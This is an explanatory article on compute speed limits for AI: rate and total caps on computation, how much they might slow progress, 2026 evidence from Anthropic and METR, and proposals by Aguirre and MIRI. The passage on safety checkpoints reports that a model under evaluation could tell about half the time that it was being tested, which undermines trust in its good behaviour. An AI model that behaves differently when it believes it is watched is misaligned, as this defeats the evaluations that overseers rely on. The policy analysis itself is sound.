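# Compute speed limits in data centres: how capping computation might slow AI progress, and what stands in the way

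## What is a compute speed limit?

A compute speed limit is a rule that caps how fast data centres may compute for artificial intelligence, or how fast the computation used for a single AI model may grow from year to year. It is meant to slow the advance of AI capabilities so that safety research and lawmaking have more time to catch up. Policy researchers were already discussing caps on computation in 2024. Slowing AI down got much more public attention in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted a slower pace.

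### Compute, and how companies spend it

In AI, "compute" means computing power, including the specialised chips that do the arithmetic and the electricity and buildings that keep them running. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine does it. Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts often use as a yardstick, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second. An "H100-equivalent" is any quantity of AI hardware with that speed.

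The two units look almost identical in print, and it is easy to confuse them. One formula connects them:

total computation (FLOP) = rate (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, which runs at 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over the 604,800 seconds in a week. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total for a whole cluster. At full speed, 10,000 H100s need about twelve days to perform 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in European law, and 1,000 need almost four months. Real clusters take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. A cap on the rate therefore makes any given total take longer to reach but doesn't prevent a developer from reaching it, while a cap on the total lets the developer get there as quickly as the hardware allows.

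Developers use compute for training and inference. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the parameters little by little until its output improves. Most developers begin with one very long run, called pre-training, and then improve the result with shorter rounds of fine-tuning on selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its answers score. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, as a data centre does when somebody types a question into a chatbot. Each question costs little, but there are so many that leading developers already spend more money on running their models than they spent on training them.

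An AI company divides a limited stock of chips, some owned and some rented, among several uses. Some chips serve customers, and others are used for capability research, which includes big training runs and the many smaller experiments that help researchers design them. The company also uses chips for safety research, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, working out why they misbehave, and building ways to keep them under control. The computing power used for experiments and training, rather than for serving customers, is usually called "research compute".

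The same chips can do all of these jobs, which is a problem for anyone who wants to slow capability research without affecting customers. It is also getting harder to tell which job a chip is doing. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports OpenAI's statement that its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work. The computation behind those agents is technically inference, since the company is running finished models, but its purpose is capability research.

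### Three meanings of "speed limit"

Most literally, a compute speed limit is a cap on FLOP/s, or rate cap. It could apply to one chip, to a cluster (many chips wired together to work as one machine), to a data centre, or to an AI system in operation. Anthony Aguirre proposed a definition for AI systems in operation in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published in 2025. He divides the compute that goes into a system's next output by the time between outputs. For a single model that answers questions at a steady rate, the result is roughly the speed of the cluster that runs it. A rate cap on a whole data centre would apply to all the computing inside, including customer service and safety research, unless it included exceptions.

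Rodriguez uses "speed limit" differently, to mean a ceiling on the computing power that a company may use to train a single model, which "only goes up slowly over time". The ceiling caps total computation, measured in FLOP, and the schedule for raising it limits how fast training compute can grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes around 20 months. If, for illustration, the ceiling doubled each year, the same increase would take 40 months.

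A ceiling on "the compute behind one model" also requires a decision about what to count, and proposals and laws differ widely on this. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, for three reasons. The known statistical relation between compute and performance was based on pre-training compute, fine-tuning usually added only around 1%, and other firms often fine-tune a model again after its release, so a regulator would have to keep measuring. The second reason is much weaker now because developers have since moved far more computation into reinforcement learning. The explanatory recitals of the EU's AI Act take a broader view and include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training data that another AI model produced, in the count.

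Aguirre's definition is broader still. It counts every computation that could have changed the model's output, tracing back through any earlier AI models to a point where a human made a significant change. If a small model learned from a large model's answers, the large model's training compute counts towards the small model's total. Without a rule like this, a company could train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and declare only the smaller one's compute.

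Aguirre's total for a model leaves out the compute used to train discarded trial models. That seems reasonable as a description of what went into one model, but it means that a total cap puts no limit on how many experiments a company may run. A rate cap on the company's data centres would cover the experiments, but the company could still reach a very large total by running for longer. This is a good reason to combine the two caps, as Aguirre's example does, with a limit of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running the model.

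The third meaning is a limit on how fast AI capabilities improve. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but said he did not mean a halt to training. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that the essay's "speed limit" was a possible limit on the rate of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy.

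A limit of this kind has no obvious unit. Amodei modelled his on the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. A critic objected in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* that, unlike missiles, which satellites can count, a rate of self-improvement cannot be counted from anywhere. The objection seems right for outside observers, which is why the discussion soon returns to compute. Anyone who wants to limit the pace of capability must either measure capability directly or limit an input to it, such as compute, and Amodei concedes in his essay that developers may be able to game limits on inputs.

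According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*, Anthropic expects that if AI ever fully improves itself, progress will depend almost entirely on available compute. If so, capping compute would come close to capping the pace of AI progress. This is the company's forecast, and no experiment has tested it.

From here on, "compute speed limit" means a rate cap or a slowly rising total cap. The usual word in 2026 for the broader idea is "pacing", which the Noahpinion blog post *Should we pace AI self-improvement* defines as intentionally slowing AI development.

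### Why people propose to limit compute

AI development needs compute, data, algorithms (the procedures that turn data into a working model) and skilled people. A government that wanted to slow progress could in principle restrict any of these. The standard argument for choosing compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The argument starts from the fact that a chip can only be in one place, whereas anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, without taking it from its owner.

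Sastry and colleagues see several practical advantages in compute being physical. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a big building that uses a lot of power. Compute is excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can prevent someone from getting chips. It is also quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and the formula above turns speed and time into a total.

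The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. A few firms dominate the design of AI chips, their manufacture, and the making of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wanted every new AI chip to include a limiting feature would therefore have only a few companies to deal with.

Heim and Koessler also point out that a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it begins, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, can check how much a customer has used without seeing what the customer did with it. Because compute costs money, a rule that applies only above a high threshold affects the richest developers and spares universities and small firms.

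None of this shows that limiting compute would be wise, and Sastry and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their illustrative policies include changing the overall pace of AI progress and enforcing "compute caps" by physically limiting the connections between chips, but they disagree widely about which of the policies, if any, would be desirable. They also list ways that controlling compute could go wrong. It could expose private data or trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever holds the controls. Restrictions give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or to build a separate supply chain beyond the regulator's reach. Some dangerous systems are small and specialised, and need little compute.

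The objection most relevant to speed limits is that algorithmic efficiency improves, so developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Rodriguez compares a compute ceiling to a limit on how much fuel a car may use, which works only until engineers build a more efficient engine. She cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones despite reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency gains steadily weaken the link between any fixed number of FLOP and a given level of risk, though they expect the change to be gradual. Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve. That could work in principle, but the agency would need a good estimate of the improvement, and the capped companies would hold much of the evidence.

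### Building bans, checkpoints and reporting thresholds

People often confuse compute speed limits with other kinds of rule, such as a ban or moratorium on building data centres. A ban stops new sites but lets existing ones run at full speed, and owners can still raise a building's FLOP/s by replacing old chips with new ones. A rate cap that applies to each site separately lets a company build as many data centres as it likes, provided each one stays under the cap. This is one reason why it matters whether the cap applies to a site, a company or a country. Neither a rate cap on data centres nor a total cap on new models would switch off the AI that people already use. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and customers would still have today's chatbots. That holds for a total cap on new models, but a tight rate cap on data centres could make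 existing services slower or more expensive.

Safety checkpoints are a different approach, in which companies build freely until a model shows some dangerous ability, such as great skill at hacking. They must then prove that they can control it before they go further. Rodriguez likes this logic because the delay lasts exactly as long as the problem, but she worries about the tests. When OpenAI had its model Astra examined in 2026, the researchers found that the model could tell around half the time that it was in a test, which makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A count of FLOP is a much cruder measure than a test of abilities, but a model cannot change the count by behaving well. This is probably the best argument for limiting an input when people fear the outputs.

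A reporting threshold imposes duties on developers who exceed it without capping their compute, though it can look like a limit because it too is a number of FLOP written into law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. A company that meets these duties may still train a model with a hundred times as much compute. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and set a separate reporting threshold, in operations per second, for large computing clusters. The government has since rescinded the order.

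Heim and Koessler defend thresholds of this sort as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They also say that compute alone should generally not determine which restrictions a developer faces, because it is only a rough proxy for capability and an even rougher one for risk. A speed limit does restrict developers on the basis of compute alone. However, Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary measures based on compute, as long as regulators could lift them once they proved unnecessary.

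No government appears to have enacted either kind of compute speed limit by early December 2026. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed in September, is voluntary. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, but no cap on compute. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" as one of five principles for future legislation. The closest measures in force are probably US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. They limit who may buy fast chips, but an American company that can pay for a million of them may run them all at full speed.

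## How much would less compute slow AI progress?

How much a cap on compute would slow AI depends on how much progress relies on compute. Developers can make a model more capable by using more compute, which usually means training a larger model on more data, or by finding better algorithms, which get more capability from each FLOP. A speed limit directly restricts the use of more compute. Its effect on algorithmic progress depends on how many experiments researchers need to run and how many chips those experiments occupy.

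### Two sources of progress

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three estimates, which range from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has meanwhile grown about fourfold a year.

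The two gains multiply. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve threefold in a year, developers end up with twelve times as much "effective compute". Capability rises by less, because each step up takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. A company that gives up a large share of its chips may therefore lose less ground than expected. The useful measure of progress is how long developers take to increase effective compute by a given multiple, such as tenfold.

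At twelvefold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 11 months. If a regulator froze training compute and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same increase would take about 25 months, so progress would continue at 44% of its previous pace. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the time would rise from about 9 months to 15, and progress would continue at 56% of its previous pace. A cap on training compute therefore slows progress less when algorithms improve faster on their own.

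Both calculations assume that a freeze would not affect algorithmic progress, which is doubtful. Researchers find better algorithms mostly by trial and error. They train many small models that each differ in one respect, compare the results, and test the best ones at a larger scale. These experiments need chips, and if a limit covered those chips too, both sources of progress would slow down.

### A formula for the pace of research

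Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put this dependence into a simple formula. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses it in a model of how long rival countries could keep an agreement to pause, but the formula itself describes a single developer:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research share × installed compute)^ε

Installed compute is all the chips the developer has running, and the research share is the fraction of them used for capability research. Research productivity rises with the capability of the developer's current models, because they help build better ones. Gan assumes it rises tenfold between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The exponent ε lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to compute. Halving compute halves the pace when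 ε = 1 and barely changes it when ε is close to 0.

Gan sets ε at one half, so research speed scales with the square root of compute. A developer with half the research compute works at √0.5, or about 71%, of its former pace, and one with a tenth works at √0.1, or about 32%. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so after two years an uncapped developer has 16 times as much as at the start. With equally capable models, its research would then run √16 = 4 times as fast as that of a developer whose compute was capped at the starting level. The real gap would be wider, because the uncapped developer would by then have better models to help with the research.

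The formula also gives the time that a freeze would add. Suppose that some stretch of progress takes T months without a limit, while compute grows at a rate g per month. Count research in "starting months", each of them the amount that the developer gets done in a month with the original compute. Because compute grows, the developer gets through more than one starting month of research in each later month, and the total over the whole stretch is

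(e^(εgT) − 1) / (εg)

Under a freeze, the developer completes one starting month of research per month, so the same expression gives the number of months the stretch would take. Research productivity cancels out because both developers pass through the same levels of capability. In Gan's scenario, the stretch between the two milestones above takes 18 months at full speed, a target taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a freeze, it would take about 32 months.

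A single cut in compute slows progress little by comparison. If a regulator took away half the developer's chips at the start and then let compute grow at the old rate, the stretch would take about 22 months. If it took away nine tenths instead, the stretch would take about 33 months, hardly longer than under a freeze that removes no chips. On these assumptions, how fast a limit lets compute grow matters much more than the level compute starts from.

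These conclusions depend on ε. The table shows what other values would imply, assuming compute doubles every six months without a cap.

| ε | Pace with half the compute | Pace with a tenth of the compute | Uncapped pace relative to a freeze after two years, at equal capability | Months that an 18-month stretch takes under a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 56% | 2 times | 24 |
| 0.45 | 73% | 35% | 3.5 times | 30 |
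| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 4 times | 32 |
| 0.75 | 59% | 18% | 8 times | 43 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 16 times | 61 |

Published values of ε are scarce. Gan's value of one half is an assumption, and so is the six-month doubling. The 0.45 in the table comes from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this model as one way to represent the relationship. The 0.45 differs slightly from Gan's ε because it covers only software progress and holds labour fixed. The two numbers are close, but both are modelling choices, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Nobody seems to have measured ε by observing a leading developer that lost a large part of its chips.

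The formula also shows how a company could get round a cap on a whole data centre. In Gan's baseline, half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. If a cap halved the total, the company could stop serving customers and use those chips for capability research, which would then have 95% of its former compute and, at ε = 1/2, more than 97% of its former pace. Dropping all customers would ruin most businesses, but a company could drop some of them.

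A freeze also slows progress less if compute would have grown slowly anyway. The research group Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's spending in mid-2024 and mid-2025 that the company's stock of compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, an uncapped developer would have nearly five times as much compute after two years. With ε at one half, its research would run about 2.2 times as fast as under a freeze, compared with four times under Gan's assumption. Epoch AI expected growth to slow further, because each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time it takes to plan and build. It also expected the slowdown to leave researchers with fewer or smaller experiments, making new algorithms harder to find. It gave no figure for this effect, which is the same link that ε describes.

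### What past innovations needed

Another approach is to ask how much compute inventors needed to develop the algorithms already in use. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, whose developers had published unusually detailed accounts of their training, and for the earlier models on which these two built. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with AI risk. The catalogue lists 36 pre-training innovations, all of which developers had used or cited as an inspiration.

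For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of all the experiments and the speed in FLOP/s of the hardware that ran them. Both can be small. The inventors of the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies modern language models, used a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, including the trial runs in which they changed one part to see what it contributed. One H100 running at full speed could repeat all of it in about eleven hours.

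Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of total computation. Most of these are faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. They can still need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of one model across many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop but ran on hardware capable of about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, equivalent to about 50 H100s. A cap on total computation would not have affected its development, but a tight enough cap on computing speed would have.

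Barnett then tested two kinds of limit against the catalogue. A FLOP cap limits how many operations each researcher or company may run in a given period, such as 10^21 FLOP a month, which is less than half of what one H100 can do in that time. A hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips that each may own and use. For every possible level of each cap, Barnett counted the innovations whose original experiments would have stayed within it.

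Even a FLOP cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, would have excluded only about half of the innovations, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work. Aguirre's example of a combined limit includes a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, which equals 100,000 H100s. A cap near that level would have had no effect on ZeRO or the transformer.

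The requirements are growing, however. Among innovations that used more than negligible computation, the FLOP used to develop each new one rose about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware rose about 2.1-fold. Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper hardware can't account for the rise. If the trends hold until 2028, the median innovation will use about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

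Several features of the method make compute look less important than it was. Published papers leave out most failed experiments and early explorations. An innovation's first paper often doesn't include the larger tests that persuaded companies to adopt it. The catalogue contains nothing from the private research of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and nothing on reinforcement learning, where developers have since put much more of their compute. On the other hand, a cap might block fewer innovations than the count suggests, because researchers with few chips would probably waste less compute, run their chips for longer and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

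A cap could also delay a discovery without preventing it. Barnett counts each innovation once, whatever its value, and checks only whether its experiments would have been legal. A limit of eight H100s per research team would still leave thousands of teams looking for ideas at once, as they did in the years the catalogue covers. Gan's formula, by contrast, concerns the total research a developer can do. So even if most experiments are small, a company with a tenth of the chips, running a tenth as many experiments, could progress much more slowly. Barnett's result is strong evidence against relying on a cap on the size of individual experiments, but weaker evidence about a cap on a company's total research compute.

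Small experiments might also miss some improvements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with combinations of each year's published training recipe and each year's public collection of training data, from 2019 to 2025. No run used more than 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in under three hours. At that size, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two multiply, that is a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or not quite doubling each year, well short of the usual estimates. The gap could be because private companies know things that nobody has published, or because some improvements appear only in large runs.

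Some algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit is small or even negative in a small training run and grows with compute. A developer under a tight cap on the size of runs might never notice them, and would gain little from them anyway. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how much this matters when better algorithms have to drive progress by themselves, which is close to the situation that a freeze on compute would create. Davidson concludes that scale-dependence does slow progress, but probably not by much. Companies most likely measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time, so most of the progress they record can't come from larger scale. This is a guess about how companies measure progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would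 settle it.

### Evidence from Anthropic in 2026

Much of the newest evidence comes from Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, so a total cap at that level would not have affected most of them. Outside estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high.

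Kaplan also compared models' capabilities with their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss.

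These comparisons weaken the case for limits that count only pre-training, but they don't show that capability no longer depends on compute. Reinforcement learning also uses chips, and the loss figures don't include how many. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if a model's final training run is now a small part of the work and much more of the compute goes into the experiments before it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that progress could speed up even if training runs barely grow, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

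METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had already looked for signs of this, spending eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

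ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. This finding is narrow, because training compute was still growing and the doubling came on top of whatever that growth contributed. Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested that Anthropic's new Mythos model might owe its jump in ability to an unusually large increase in training compute, and METR ruled this explanation out. METR thought the most likely cause was Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It saw no convincing sign that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold the company back in the next twelve months, but its view on such bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

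The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

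### Why experiments may still hold research back

Even if AI has made Anthropic's researchers much faster, a limit on compute could still slow progress, because they need compute to run their experiments. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay that appeared before METR's report, puts the gain in engineering speed from AI tools at one leading company at 1.6 times, and the gain in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, and better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as on labour. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar result. Even if engineering were all of the labour, speeding it up 1.6 times with no additional compute would raise the pace by a factor of 1.6^0.55, or about 1.3.

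Tadepalli uses this to dispute METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With the same exponents and a fixed amount of compute, labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace of software progress. If compute grows along with labour, doubling both is enough. A company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more compute, and Tadepalli argues that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. This implies that regulators who want to slow progress should restrict compute for research and development.

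The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is that it infers the increase in research compute from the incentive. METR's researchers saw some of the company's actual figures and reported no shortage. But a company that keeps adding chips as its researchers speed up wouldn't run short, so METR would have found no shortage even if Tadepalli were right. METR's finding also describes a company free to buy as much compute as it could afford, and a company under a cap would not have that freedom. The observations from 2026 show that progress can accelerate without faster growth in training compute. Probably the most important gap in the evidence is that none of them comes from a company whose research compute had stopped growing.

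AI agents that do research also run on chips, so a compute cap could reduce research labour as well as experiments. In Greenblatt's model, halving the compute for experiments while labour stays the same reduces the pace of progress to 73% of what it was. If AI agents did nearly all the labour, and the same cap halved the number of agents a company could run, the pace would fall by half, as if ε had risen to 1. Better algorithms would offset some of this by letting each chip run more agents. Even so, a cap on research compute should slow progress more as companies hand over more of their research to AI, provided that it covers the inference used to run the agents as well as training. A cap on only the compute used to train each new model would not slow the agents or most of the experiments.

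## What limits have been proposed, and what would they allow?

Published proposals differ by a factor of a thousand on how large a training run the law should allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements, of which only four include a figure. The strictest would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27. The strictest and loosest limits are both meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but their proponents disagree about how far short of it developers have to stop. Some proposals from 2026 set no FLOP limit and instead regulate how a company divides its chips between customers and research.

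Several plans limit both total computation and speed. Depending on the plan, a cluster running at the permitted speed would take from under four months to more than three years to reach the forbidden total.

### A cap on each model and each running system

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes hard caps on the computation used to train a neural network and on how fast the network runs. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he sets the training cap at 10^27 FLOP and the speed cap at 10^20 FLOP/s, and says governments could adjust both. An earlier version of the essay, *Close the gates* (2023), had already called for both caps to be imposed indefinitely. When he wrote the chapter in early 2025, no developer had used as much as 10^27 FLOP to train a model. He treats the caps as a backstop against superintelligence.

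A cluster running at the rate cap, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, performs 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Aguirre would also make companies report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. About 1,000 H100s run at 10^18 FLOP/s, and they would also take 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The largest clusters had already reached Aguirre's rate cap when he proposed it. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Elon Musk's xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, to train Grok 3, and some of the largest AI supercomputers had hundreds of thousands of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If each matched an H100, they would be enough for about 200 clusters running at the cap.

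Owning a larger cluster would still be legal, because Aguirre's rate cap applies to the compute behind one system's outputs. A company with 500,000 H100s could run five systems at the limit. It could also use all the chips to train one model, since his definition of the rate doesn't cover training. The total cap would still apply, and the company would reach it in 23 days.

The rule is less clear about a chatbot with millions of users. Under the definition in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, one person's question would not normally count towards another person's answer, so even a very popular service would stay far below the cap. But if regulators used the appendixes' shortcut of measuring the speed of the whole cluster, they would count all the users together, which might put the biggest services over the limit. A regulator would have to choose between these readings. The choice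 matters less for a large group of AI agents that pass work to one another, because each agent's output depends on the others' and the whole group counts as one system. The rate cap would therefore limit how many agents could work together on AI research.

Aguirre doesn't expect his caps to stop AI that matches human experts, because only a much lower limit could do that. For systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality, he would rely on strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its product causes, even without proof of carelessness. Developers could avoid strict liability by proving that a system is weak, narrow, passive or safe, or by staying below a compute threshold set at no more than a tenth of the caps.

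He would start with the United States, whose government would ask companies that are based there, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It could withdraw the request if other countries refused to follow. The international agency that sets the cap, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would come later and could raise the cap if developers proved that larger models were safe.

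The cap already needs lowering. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer in late 2026 needs only about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match what took 10^27 in early 2025. Kaplan says most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26, so an unchanged cap would leave room for a tenfold increase. Aguirre's broader way of counting would leave less room. The reporting rule has the opposite problem, because faster hardware will make it apply to smaller and smaller owners. Aguirre estimates that about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth around $5 million, already reach 10^18 FLOP/s.

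### A ban that 16 chips would take two years to break

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a limit a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone. The total cap would not rise on a schedule, and the halt could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving safety problems.

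Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also lists a separate ban on using more than 10^23 FLOP to train a model further after its main run. Without one, companies could keep improving their existing models through reinforcement learning. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at peak speed passes 10^23 FLOP in under three hours and 10^24 in about 28 hours, so an inspector visiting once a week could easily miss a violation. This is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing access to large groups of chips, and why they would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

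Sixteen H100s at peak speed perform 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so they need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, the chips would need about four years. Reaching Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP at peak speed would take them about 2,000 years. But the same chips pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The chip rule therefore protects well against secret breaches of the ban, but hardly at all against someone who skips the approval required for medium-sized runs.

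The two-year margin also shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, and 16 H100s could finish it in 80 days. A single invention can have a similar effect at once. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. Eventually, governments would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

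They would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Barnett's catalogue supports the need for a ban, since 16 unmonitored chips would have been fast enough for at least about half of the innovations it lists.

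The obvious objection to the ban is that its threshold is too low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model and OpenAI about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Neither model caused a catastrophe, yet a ban at 10^24 would stop other companies from training at the same scale. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They add that better algorithms will make a 10^24 model more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. But the research ban is supposed to prevent improvements after it begins, so this second reason covers only earlier ones, and the case for such a low limit rests mostly on caution.

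People could keep using today's AI, while inspectors checked that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. The agreement doesn't limit how much inference a company may do, which is a weakness if existing models can do most of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues recognise this, and say governments would need more invasive controls if they waited until developers had trained such models. OpenAI's account of how much research work its agents already do suggests that such models may be close.

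They also acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead.

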